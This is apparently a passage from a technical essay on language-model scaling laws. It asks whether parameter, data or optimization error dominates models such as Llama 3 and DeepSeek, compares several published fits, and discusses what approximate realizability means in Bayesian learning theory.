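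Most of the evidence from language models suggests that the optimizer changes the constants in the scaling law and not the exponents. In the comparison with MuonMD, the fitted compute exponents of the three optimizers were nearly identical. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes a law in which all optimizers share their exponents and each has its own rescaling factors. Sharing the exponents makes the fit more stable, but it assumes that they don't depend on the optimizer. A theoretical study, *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026), considers a model that has to learn a sharply peaked distribution, as language models do. Plain stochastic gradient descent and Adam follow differently shaped loss curves, but with the best learning rate for each number of examples D, the loss falls as D^{−1/3} for both. By this account,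 the optimizer affects how much a model learns per update but not how much it can learn per example.

Ramani and Jain found the opposite in a regression model with fixed random features. They compared ordinary gradient descent with simplified versions of AdamW and Muon, and with the exact least-squares solution. The exponent relating loss to model size depended on the method, and more strongly when the input variances fell off steeply. In the table, s measures that steepness, which they take to be near 1 for natural language.

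| Method | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| AdamW stand-in | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Muon stand-in | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Exact solution | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

All four methods choose from the same hypothesis class and minimize the same loss, so the approximation error is the same in every row. The iterative methods had 2,000 steps at every model size, and gradient descent had not converged by then. At s = 1, its losses give a fitted exponent of 0.12, while the exact solution improves more than twice as fast with model size. The apparent parameter term in the gradient descent losses is largely optimization error, so a researcher who saw only those losses would wrongly conclude that larger models of this kind barely improve.

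This should affect language models less, because developers train larger models for more updates. When a fit includes runs of widely different lengths, it correctly attributes error that more tokens would remove to the data term. Only error that persists however long the run is can be wrongly attributed to the parameter term.

*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) gives some reason to think that imperfect optimization contributes to the error. It compares how the rank of networks, roughly the number of independent directions they use, grows with scale under AdamW and under Muon. On the clearest measure, across all the learning rates tested, the largest reliable growth exponent for AdamW was 0.44 and the smallest for Muon was 0.80. Networks of the same shape can therefore leave very different amounts of their capacity unused, and tuning AdamW's learning rate doesn't close the gap.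 But rank doesn't directly measure loss, and nobody has yet measured how many nats a better optimizer would remove from the parameter term of a model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

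## Which error term is largest in the models people use?

People say an error "dominates" a model when it is the largest, when extra compute would reduce it most, or when it corresponds to the resource the developer lacks. These can be different errors in the same model.

### Three meanings of "dominates"

The fitted law gives the size of each error directly, as a parameter term and a data term. The benefit of extra training compute also depends on the exponents, because 1% more parameters removes about α% of the parameter term, and 1% more tokens removes about β% of the data term. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, α and β are nearly equal, so a given reduction in loss takes less compute when it comes from the larger term. Qin and colleagues fitted α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. With those values, a compute-optimal model's parameter term is 1.5 times its data term, yet the same small percentage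 increase in parameters or tokens would reduce the loss equally.

Once serving is counted, the largest error term may not be the one most worth reducing, even when the exponents match. Under the refitted law, doubling the parameters of Llama 3 8B would lower its loss by 0.037 nats, and doubling its training tokens would lower it by 0.007. If only training compute mattered, adding parameters would be about five times as effective. But extra parameters also increase the compute needed for every token the model serves. For a developer who expects to serve 190 trillion tokens, the demand at which 8B is the most compute-efficient size, a little more compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes to parameters or to training tokens, even though the parameter term is still 5.5 times the data term.

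A developer that has run out of text can have either a data-limited or a parameter-limited model. Suppose a developer has 15 trillion unique tokens, uses each token once, and has a budget of 10^27 operations. A dense model that uses the whole budget has 11 trillion parameters. Under the refitted law, its parameter term is 0.014 nats and its data term is 0.032 nats, so it is data-limited. An 8B model trained on the same text uses less than 0.1% of the budget. It has the same data term but a parameter term of 0.173 nats, so it is parameter-limited, and unlimited new text would remove only 15% of its reducible loss.

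Some leading developers may be less short of text than a budget of 10^27 operations implies. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this, and his fellow co-founder Kaplan repeated it in the post that the article covers. At 10^26 operations, a compute-optimal dense model needs about 26 trillion tokens at Meta's ratio of 41 per parameter, and a very sparse one needs about 60 trillion at 220 per active parameter. Both are about a third of the demand at 10^27. The 45 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash would cover the dense model but not the sparse one.

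### The two terms in dense models

The table applies the refitted law to eight dense models and one small, openly documented one, in order of tokens per parameter.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Parameter term divided by data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.45 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 1.4 |
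| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 0.081 | 0.032 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 248 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 0.182 | 0.066 | 2.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 870 | 0.182 | 0.044 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 5.5 |
| SmolLM3 | 3,700 | 0.244 | 0.035 | 6.9 |

GPT-3 is the only data-limited model here. The data and parameter terms are balanced in Chinchilla and nearly balanced in Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 3 70B has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on nearly eleven times as much text, which more than halves the data term and leaves the parameter term unchanged. In the small models, the parameter term makes up 73% to 87% of the reducible loss.

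### Do other fits agree?

These values come from one set of constants, so the next table repeats the comparison with three other sets. Each entry is the parameter term divided by the data term, and a value above 1 means the model is parameter-limited. The first column uses Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded exponents. The rounded ones they published give 2.1 for Llama 3 8B instead of 2.5. The third column uses Sardana and colleagues' fit to all 47 of their runs.

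| Model | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Sardana and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.80 |
| Chinchilla | 0.60 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.66 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 10.5 |

Both overtrained Llama models are parameter-limited under all four fits, but the margin for the 8B model varies by a factor of four. For the other three models, which term is larger depends on the fit. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest dense model here, is data-limited with the original constants and parameter-limited with the others.

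The fits disagree about how many tokens per parameter make the two terms equal. For models of 8 to 405 billion parameters, the number is 15 to 18 with the refitted constants, 80 to 170 with the original ones, and below 10 with the other two fits. A dense model in this size range with more than about 170 tokens per parameter is therefore parameter-limited on every fit. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Large 2 (235 tokens per parameter), EXAONE 4.0 32B (438) and Qwen2.5-32B (554) are all above that level. Nemotron-4 340B has 26, and the fits disagree about which of its terms is larger.

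Including longer training runs in the fit strengthens the conclusion that the parameter term is larger than the data term in small models. When Sardana and colleagues used only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, their constants gave Llama 3 8B a parameter term 2.3 times its data term. Adding runs up to 500 tokens per parameter raised the ratio to 3.2, and adding the longest runs raised it to 5.8. They published the exponents to two decimals, and this rounding can change the ratios by up to 30%. The longest runs used a model with only 150 million parameters, which none of the fits described well, so the upward trend is better evidence than the 5.8 figure.

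### Why the size of the parameter term is uncertain

The fits disagree far more about the sizes of the terms than about their order. The parameter term of Llama 3 8B is 0.17 nats on the refitted law, 0.32 with Qin and colleagues' constants and 0.56 with Sardana and colleagues'. Part of the difference comes from the text and the tokenizer, but part comes from E. Long runs at one model size show roughly where the loss levels off, which is E + A/N^α. Splitting that sum into its two parts means extrapolating to a network of unlimited size. For an 8B model, the refit and Sardana and colleagues' fit put the sum at 1.99 and 2.01, which is nearly the same, but they put E at 1.82 and 1.45. (The two studies used different text, so the close match is partly luck.)

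An error in E therefore moves loss into or out of the parameter term. On the refitted law, E would have to be about 0.14 nats higher for the two terms of Llama 3 8B to be equal, nearly five times its standard error of 0.03. For Llama 3.1 405B, a rise of 0.013 nats would be enough, less than half a standard error. This test is rough, because changing E would also change the other constants, but it explains why the conclusion about which term is larger is well supported for small models and weakly supported for the largest.

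Schaipp gives another reason for caution. Fits of the same law to two collections of training runs gave quite different values of E, A and α. Schaipp suspects that differences in training set-up are the cause, because one collection used a different optimizer setting for its larger models than for its smaller ones. Such a setting affects how the loss falls with model size, and that effect becomes part of the fitted parameter term.

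None of the fits covers the models in the table. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of Llama 3 8B's size, but for at most a thirtieth as long. For Llama 3.1 405B, their fit has to extrapolate in both model size and training length. Qin and colleagues' largest model had 600 million parameters. The difference in tokenizers matters less, because Llama 3's tokenizer fits 24% more English into each token than Llama 2's, and 24% more text would lower the data term by only 8%. Better filtering of the text could matter more, since it can change all the constants.

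### Total or active parameters?

For a mixture-of-experts model, N could mean the total or the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, or 400 per active parameter. The refitted law gives it a data term of 0.032 nats and a parameter term of 0.037 nats with the total count or 0.102 nats with the active count. The model is almost balanced by the first count and clearly parameter-limited by the second. Fits to dense models can't determine which count is right, because the two are equal in a dense model.

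The best ratio of tokens to active parameters in sparse models gives a clue. Suppose each active parameter of a sparse model is worth k parameters of a dense one, so that the parameter term becomes A/(kN_a)^α, where N_a is the active count. Training still takes about 6N_aD operations. Minimizing the loss at fixed compute, as for a dense model, gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{(k N_a)^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad \text{so that, if } \alpha = \beta, \qquad \frac{D}{N_a} = k \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

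In a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the best number of tokens per active parameter is k times the value for a dense model. For a model that uses 3% of its parameters on each token, k would be 1 if only active parameters mattered and about 33 if all parameters counted equally. The LessWrong post *On AI scaling* estimates that k is about 6 for such a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, would then be equivalent to a dense model with roughly 290 billion parameters.

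Six is close to the square root of 33, so this effective size is about the geometric mean of the two counts. The next table applies that rule to other models. The rule rests on a single estimate for one level of sparsity, so the middle column only illustrates where the answer may lie.

| Model | Data term | Parameter term, total count | Parameter term, geometric mean | Parameter term, active count |
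|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.102 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.059 | 0.107 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.146 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.092 |

With the geometric mean, the parameter term is about twice the data term in three of the models and 3.6 times the data term in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. By this count, these models are parameter-limited, but less so than a dense model with the same number of active parameters. The result still depends on the constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants and the total parameter count, DeepSeek-V3 is data-limited, with a data term 1.8 times its parameter term.

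An intermediate size is plausible because all the parameters can store information, but only the active ones take part in computing a given prediction. Memory for facts seems to depend on the total count. In Li's test of obscure factual knowledge, accuracy was closely related to size for models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the total count of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tasks that need more computation per token may depend more on the active count, so the best value of N could vary with the kind of text.

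Sparsity may also cause the dense law to understate the data term. The law assumes that every parameter is trained on every token, but an average parameter in DeepSeek-V3 is active on only 5.5% of the tokens, or about 0.8 trillion of the 14.8 trillion. If so, the two terms are closer together than the law predicts.

The mixture-of-experts design also weakens the link between the size of an error and the compute needed to reduce it. A developer can reduce the parameter term by adding experts without raising the number of active parameters, which takes more memory but few extra operations per token. In a dense model, the same reduction would require more compute for every token in training and serving.

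### From two terms to three errors

The parameter and data terms don't correspond exactly to approximation, estimation and optimization error. But estimation error vanishes as the sample grows, so all of it must be in the data term, which is 0.032 nats for Llama 3 8B. On the refitted law, estimation error therefore can't be the largest error in this model.

Optimization error could be the largest source of error in Llama 3 8B, because the parameter term of 0.173 nats may include some of it. Optimization error would have to make up more than half of the parameter term to exceed approximation error if the data term were entirely estimation error, but 41% would be enough if the data term were entirely optimization error. The true share is unknown, so "parameter-limited" is a safer description of the model than "limited by approximation error". Approximation error is still more likely than optimization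 error to be the largest if developers' training methods are reasonably good.

N and D don't fully describe the training of a distilled model. A student model can learn from the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position, while ordinary training uses only the actual next token. Each token then carries more information, so distillation should reduce the data term more than the token count suggests. It can't reduce approximation error, which depends only on the student's network and the true distribution, so a distilled small model is probably even more parameter-limited than its token count implies. But if a student's loss fell below the minimum that the law predicts for its size, that would show that part of the parameter term had been optimization error.

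A scaling law for distilled models, which probably include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have to account for the teacher model. Qin and colleagues cite Busbridge and colleagues, who fit such a law and use it to divide compute between teacher and student.

### What the leading developers' loss figures show

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish N and D for their main models, but both have now published loss curves. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses on held-out code as about 0.99 nats per token for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. Assuming the units are consistent, GPT-4 had at least 0.15 nats per token of error that a better model could remove.

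Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same plot against training compute, but even that would not separate N from D or show which error fell. A larger network, more text, a better optimizer or more code in the training mix could each lower the loss on code. GPT-4.5 is the closest to a test of size. Faisal puts its loss at about 0.876, compared with 0.902 to 0.904 for GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes the better score to the model's larger size. If size were the only difference, GPT-4o would have a parameter term of at least 0.026 nats on this text, but OpenAI has not published enough to rule out differences in data and training.

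The measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A token that covers more text is harder to predict, so without a correction the newer model would look worse than it is. The test set is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would exaggerate their progress on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, and found that the choice of text made little difference. This answers Ord's objection for open models but not for OpenAI's.

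Anthropic's curve covers models from Claude 1 to its latest internal ones. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so, as Kaplan notes, only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. We can't use them to tell whether Claude or GPT models have less error. The disclosure about training compute is more informative, because 10^26 operations is only 2.6 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Under the refitted law, that increase lowers the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model by about 16%. Faisal reports that algorithms have improved faster than compute has grown, which suggests that recent gains came largely from changes to the law's constants. A fit to models from 2022 can't predict those changes, which could have changed the relative sizes of the error terms.

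### Abilities that the loss leaves out

All of these terms describe the pretrained predictor, but the models people use have also been through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than these three models but scores 137, below o1 and o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

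Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress is of this kind. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov used a linear fit to predict each model's capability score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half that pace was possible without improvement in the base model's predictions.

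The estimate may not carry over to closed models, and release date is a proxy for everything that changed over time, including better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer. Still, the estimate limits what can be inferred about a finished assistant from the largest error term. A parameter-limited base model can become much more useful with no change in N, D or pretraining loss, so the term that dominates its loss need not be the main obstacle to doing the tasks people give it.

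## What does each regime mean for approximate realizability?

The scaling law refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts nearly the same reducible loss for GPT-3 and Llama 3 8B, 0.19 and 0.21 nats per token. But the parameter term is 0.059 nats for GPT-3 and 0.173 for Llama. If that term measures approximation error, GPT-3's hypothesis class is approximately realizable at a tolerance of 0.1 nats and Llama's is not, even though the trained models predict text about equally well. What we can infer about a hypothesis class from a model's loss therefore depends on which error is largest.

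### What more data does when the class is too small

Suppose the next token is always A or B. A has probability 0.9 after half of all contexts and 0.1 after the other half, but every predictor in the class gives A the same probability q everywhere. The best choice is q = 0.5, which has an excess loss of 0.368 nats. A Bayesian learner, which starts with a spread of beliefs about q and updates them on each token, becomes increasingly certain of this value. After 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation of its beliefs is about 0.005. Its forecasts are calibrated, since A comes next half of the time, and it cannot tell from its beliefs that a much better predictor exists outside the class.

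The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). The reason is visible in the odds between two members of the class, q₁ and q₂. After n tokens, the log of the posterior odds is

$$\log\frac{\pi(q_1)}{\pi(q_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{q_1(t_i \mid h_i)}{q_2(t_i \mid h_i)} \;\approx\; n\left[R(q_2) - R(q_1)\right]$$

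where π is the prior probability and R the expected loss. An advantage of only 0.001 nats per token gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 after 10,000 tokens. The posterior therefore concentrates on the members with the lowest expected loss, whether or not the truth is among them.

If several members tie for the lowest loss, the posterior need not settle on one. Suppose the class in the example contains only q = 0.25 and q = 0.75. Each A multiplies the odds by three and each B divides them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 10,000 tokens the posterior typically puts almost all its weight on one value, with odds of around e^110 to 1, but the favored value will switch infinitely often as more tokens arrive.

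Halbert White proved the corresponding result for maximum likelihood in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). The estimate converges to the member of the class with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the predictor f_F of the error decomposition. Minimizing log loss is the same as maximizing likelihood, so this result describes what a language model's training would achieve if the optimizer always found the best fit. White also showed that the usual formula for the estimate's variance is wrong when the class leaves out the truth. The correct variance is H⁻¹VH⁻¹/n, where H is the average curvature of the loss and V is the variance of its gradient. The two matrices are equal if the model is correct, so a difference between them is a sign of misspecification.

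These theorems don't apply exactly to neural networks. They are simplest when one setting of the parameters is best, but swapping two hidden units of a network changes its weights without changing its predictions, so no single setting is best. The conclusion about predictors is still relevant to a parameter-limited model. Training on more text moves the model towards the best predictor in its class but doesn't reduce the gap between that predictor and the ideal one.

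This distance is also hard to detect by comparing models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared groups of similar networks, many of which differed only in random seed. They averaged the networks' log-probabilities and split the typical network's excess loss into the part that averaging removes and the part that remains. Disagreement between the networks reflects only the part that averaging removes. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced that part by about 30% and the remainder by about 45%.

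The remainder measures approximation error imperfectly. An average of several networks may lie outside the class and predict better than any network in it, which makes the remainder too small. The networks may also share errors from their common text or training method, which makes it too large.

### When the class is good enough but the model is not

The best member of a data-limited model's class may predict much better than the model itself. Under the refitted law, GPT-3 would have needed about 2.7 trillion tokens, nine times as many as it had, to bring its data term down to the size of its parameter term. Training on those extra tokens would not have changed the class or the tolerance at which it is approximately realizable. Kim and colleagues' distilled model, which improved on ordinary training by 0.21 nats at the same size, is direct evidence that a class can contain a better predictor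 than ordinary training finds.

An optimization-limited model can be even further from the best member of its class. Suppose a corpus consists of English encrypted with one fixed secret key. A large enough network can, with the right weights, decrypt the text and predict the English, so the approximation error is small. A short passage is enough to determine the key in principle, because almost every wrong key turns the passage into nonsense. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible search finds the key, so training produces a model that predicts random characters, even with a larger class or more text.

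For such a model, the nominal class (all settings of the weights) matters less than the set of predictors that training can reach. The reachable set is only part of the class, so its best predictor is no better than the best one in the class. The parameter term of a fitted law depends on the training recipe, so it describes the reachable set. The full class may therefore be approximately realizable at a smaller tolerance than the term suggests.

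Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some evidence that language models don't simply converge on the best predictor in their class. If the best predictor is unique and training finds it, separately trained networks should agree more as their training data grows. But in small models that predict one character at a time, disagreement changed little once the networks had seen 25 bytes of text per parameter. Either the class contains several predictors of about equal quality, or training stops short of the best one. Networks that shared more of their training before branching also disagreed less, so early training seems to restrict which predictors a network can become.

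### How large must a network be for a given tolerance?

If we take the parameter term at face value, the size needed for a tolerance ε follows from setting A/N^α = ε:

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\epsilon}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The table uses the refitted constants. The third column gives the number of tokens at which the data term would also equal ε, so a model trained on that many tokens would be 2ε above the fitted floor.

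| Tolerance ε (nats per token) | Parameters | Training tokens for an equal data term | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3B | 0.10T | 3 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | 39B | 0.64T | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| 0.05 | 285B | 4.3T | 7 × 10^24 |
| 0.02 | 4.0T | 52T | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 0.01 | 29T | 348T | 6 × 10^28 |

Each tenfold reduction in ε takes about 750 times as many parameters. The last row also requires more text than the effective stock, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated at about 300 trillion tokens.

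Only the first row is within the range of the experiments. The largest model in the 2022 runs had 16 billion parameters, which corresponds to a parameter term of 0.136 nats, so smaller values are extrapolations and are very sensitive to small errors in the exponent α. If we hold the parameter term fixed for a model with one billion parameters and move α up or down by its standard error of 0.02, the size needed for a tolerance of 0.05 ranges from 210 to 400 billion parameters, and the size needed for 0.01 ranges from 17 to 55 trillion.

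Other fits disagree by much more than that:

| Constants | Parameters for ε = 0.1 | Parameters for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 39B | 285B |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 44B | 340B |
| Qin and colleagues | 500B | 5.8T |
| Sardana and colleagues, all runs | about 110T | about 5,000T |

Rounding in the published exponent alone could change the entries in the last row by a factor of about three, but the fits' estimates of the size needed for a tolerance of 0.05 differ by a factor of thousands.

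### Why a small gap per token can still be large

A gap of 0.17 nats per token, about the size of Llama 3 8B's parameter term, adds up to about 170 nats over 1,000 tokens. The ideal predictor therefore typically assigns a passage of that length e^170, or about 10^74, times as much probability as the best model in the class does, even though the gap is small next to a total loss of around two nats per token.

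Someone who knew the true distribution could use this difference to tell the two apart. On human text, the evidence against the model grows by an average of 0.17 nats per token and reaches odds of 100 to 1 after about 27 tokens. With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, reaching those odds would take about 460 tokens.

By Pinsker's inequality, if the average divergence is ε, the individual forecasts' probabilities for any event about the next token differ on average by at most √(ε/2). This is 0.29 for ε = 0.17 and 0.07 for ε = 0.01. For a whole sequence of n tokens, the limit is √(nε/2). With ε = 0.17, this exceeds one for sequences of 12 or more tokens, so it places no constraint on the forecasts at those lengths.

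The same gap is modest for other purposes, such as compression. The best model in the class would use about 31 more bytes than the ideal predictor to compress a 1,000-token passage, and the ideal predictor would need about 330 bytes if the fitted floor is the entropy. A user who wants good predictions on average may not notice the difference, but generating long texts with the same distribution as human writing requires a far smaller ε.

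The average also doesn't show how the error is distributed across tokens. A gap of 0.17 nats could come from a slight error on every token, or from an error of 17 nats on one token in a hundred. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as networks get larger, disagreement between them falls more slowly on hard-to-predict tokens, so these tokens account for a growing share of the disagreement.

### Guarantees that need the truth in the prior

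Many results in Bayesian learning theory assume exact realizability in the sense that the true distribution has positive prior probability. They give much stronger guarantees than approximate realizability does. A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted mixture of all its hypotheses, so the probability it gives to a text x is at least π(h)h(x) for every hypothesis h. Taking logarithms,

$$-\log P(x) \;\le\; -\log h(x) + \log\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

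A Bayesian learner's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis h by at most log(1/π(h)), where π(h) is the prior probability of h, however long the text is. If the truth has a prior probability of one in a million, the expected total excess loss over all future text is at most 13.8 nats, so the excess per token shrinks towards zero. In the encryption example, a uniform prior over 256-bit keys adds at most about 177 nats in total, so a Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power would learn the key almost at once.

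If the best hypothesis is instead ε nats per token worse than the truth, the bound on the expected total excess over n tokens becomes

$$\log\frac{1}{\pi(h)} + n\epsilon$$

The second term has no upper limit. With the same prior and a gap of 0.17 nats, it exceeds the first after 81 tokens. The guarantee of finite total error under exact realizability therefore no longer holds when realizability is only approximate, however small ε is.

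The bound is still useful for separating a lack of text from a failure to use it. Suppose a learner gave equal prior probability to every setting of Llama 3 8B's weights, stored in 16 bits each. Then log(1/π) is 16 × 8 billion × 0.693, or about 8.9 × 10^10 nats. Over 15 trillion tokens, that is 0.006 nats per token, less than a fifth of the 0.032 data term that the refitted law gives the model. No computer could run this learner, and the mixture it uses is not itself a network of that size. But the bound suggests that the text contained enough information to come much closer to the best member, so most of the data term would be a failure of the training method. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same bound is 0.55 nats per token, which is too loose to support this conclusion.

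In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) doubt the realizability assumption for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent would have to contain a fully detailed model of its environment, including itself, and that model would be as large as the whole agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis, avoids the problem only by being far larger than the environment it learns about.

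The prediction bound still holds without realizability, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because it compares the learner only with the hypotheses in its own prior. But if the truth isn't in that prior, the learner may be badly calibrated, its posterior may oscillate forever (as in the example with q = 0.25 and q = 0.75), and its estimates of averages, hidden variables or causal structure may be wrong. A small average loss on text doesn't rule out any of these problems, since a scaling law measures fit to typical training text, not to rare cases or to the world the text describes.

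Demski and Garrabrant's argument applies only partly to pretraining. A fixed collection of text doesn't change in response to the model that learns from it, so assuming realizability is at least consistent, even if the assumption is false. In a game between agents that predict each other, the assumption can be contradictory. They compare this to drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. A model whose outputs influence the text it has to predict is closer to the game.

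### Is the fitted floor the entropy of text?

All the tolerances above are distances from the fitted floor E. They are distances from the ideal predictor only if E equals the entropy of the text. Fitted values of E run from about zero to more than two. Differences in text and tokenizer explain part of this range, but E also changes a great deal when researchers fit the same runs in another way, or fit a different selection of them. (In the table, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

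| Runs | One fit | Another fit |
|---|---|---|
| Schaipp, larger collection | Usual law: 1.26 | Separate terms for batch size and updates: about 0 |
| *Skaling*, public grid of 404 runs | Additive law: 0.45 | Law with interaction: 0.03 |
| *Skaling*, its own grid | Additive law: 1.75 | Law with interaction: 1.14 |
| *Skaling*, cheap edges of its own grid | Additive law: 2.16 | Law with interaction: 1.18 |
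| Sardana and colleagues | Up to 100 tokens per parameter: 0.17 | All runs: 1.45 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | Original fit: 1.69 | Refit to recovered data: 1.82 |

Qin and colleagues estimate E at 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. The width of that interval, 0.6, is more than three times the size of Llama 3 8B's parameter term under the refitted law.

E is uncertain because all these fits extrapolate to it. When the data covers only the steep part of the loss curve, a high E with a reducible loss that falls quickly can look much like a low E with one that falls slowly. The colour scale from which Besiroglu and colleagues recovered their losses starts at 2.00, so their E is at least 0.18 nats below the loss of any run they used. The lowest loss in Schaipp's larger collection is 2.12. Schaipp says that an E near zero can't be right for ordinary text. A mild penalty on extreme values raised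 the fitted E to 0.73 and hardly changed the recommended batch sizes. In *Skaling*, too, none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determines the total loss but not how much of it is constant.

The standard error of 0.03 on the refitted E assumes the form of the law is correct, so it doesn't include this ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined another source of error, the fitting program. In four published sets of runs, including the recovered DeepMind data, they searched for alternative constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extrapolated each fit to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the dataset, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Some of this spread comes from poor optimization, since the standard procedure's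 fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But in a synthetic example, two fits within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75.

Even a perfectly fitted E could differ from the entropy, because it includes any error that every model in the family shares. Let F_N be the class of networks with N parameters and F_∞ the union of these classes over all sizes. The approximation error then splits into

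$$\Big[\inf_{F_N} R - \inf_{F_\infty} R\Big] + \Big[\inf_{F_\infty} R - R(p^*)\Big]$$

The first bracket shrinks as N grows and appears in the parameter term. The second is the same for every N, so no experiment that varies only N and D can separate it from the entropy.

A limited context window is the plainest example. A model that sees at most s earlier tokens can't achieve a loss below the entropy of the next token given those s tokens, which is at least as high as the entropy given all the preceding text. Hoffmann and colleagues define their ideal predictor over contexts up to the maximum sequence length, so even in theory, their E is the entropy given a limited context. Scheibner and colleagues found that longer contexts still help at 10,000 characters, and confirmed the underlying correlations in the text without using a model. How much a longer window would lower E for DeepMind's text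 is unknown.

*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of open models to an unlimited context. On C4, a collection of web text, four models come out between 0.71 and 0.84 bits per character. The entropy of the text is the same for all of them, so at least one model must have an error of 0.13 bits per character or more, if the extrapolations are right. (The comparison has to be per character, because the model with the lowest limit per character, DCLM, has the highest limit per token.)

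These limits are upper bounds on the entropy and still include the models' own errors. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) therefore measures how entropy falls with context length using only short contexts, where the losses have begun to converge as the training set grows.

A finite dataset can have almost no entropy even if the loss floor on new text is not near zero. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found a substantial floor for program code with the usual scaling law and almost none with a more flexible one. The paper argues for the low value on the grounds that nearly every long context in a finite dataset occurs only once, so the next token is fully determined. That argument gives the entropy of the dataset, which a model could reach by memorizing it. Loss on new text depends on all the continuations a context could have had, even if the dataset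 contains only one of them.

The consequences for realizability depend on why E differs from the entropy. Suppose the true entropy is 0.3 nats per token below the fitted floor. If the gap arises because the reducible loss falls more slowly than the law predicts, larger networks will eventually pass the floor and get arbitrarily close to the ideal predictor. If it comes from an error that all the models share, no network of any size will get within 0.3 nats of the ideal predictor until developers change the context window or the architecture. A gap this large is plausible, since Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider a range of floors for recent web text spanning 0.07 nats per byte, or about 0.3 nats per token at four bytes per token.

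### Are large networks approximately realizable?

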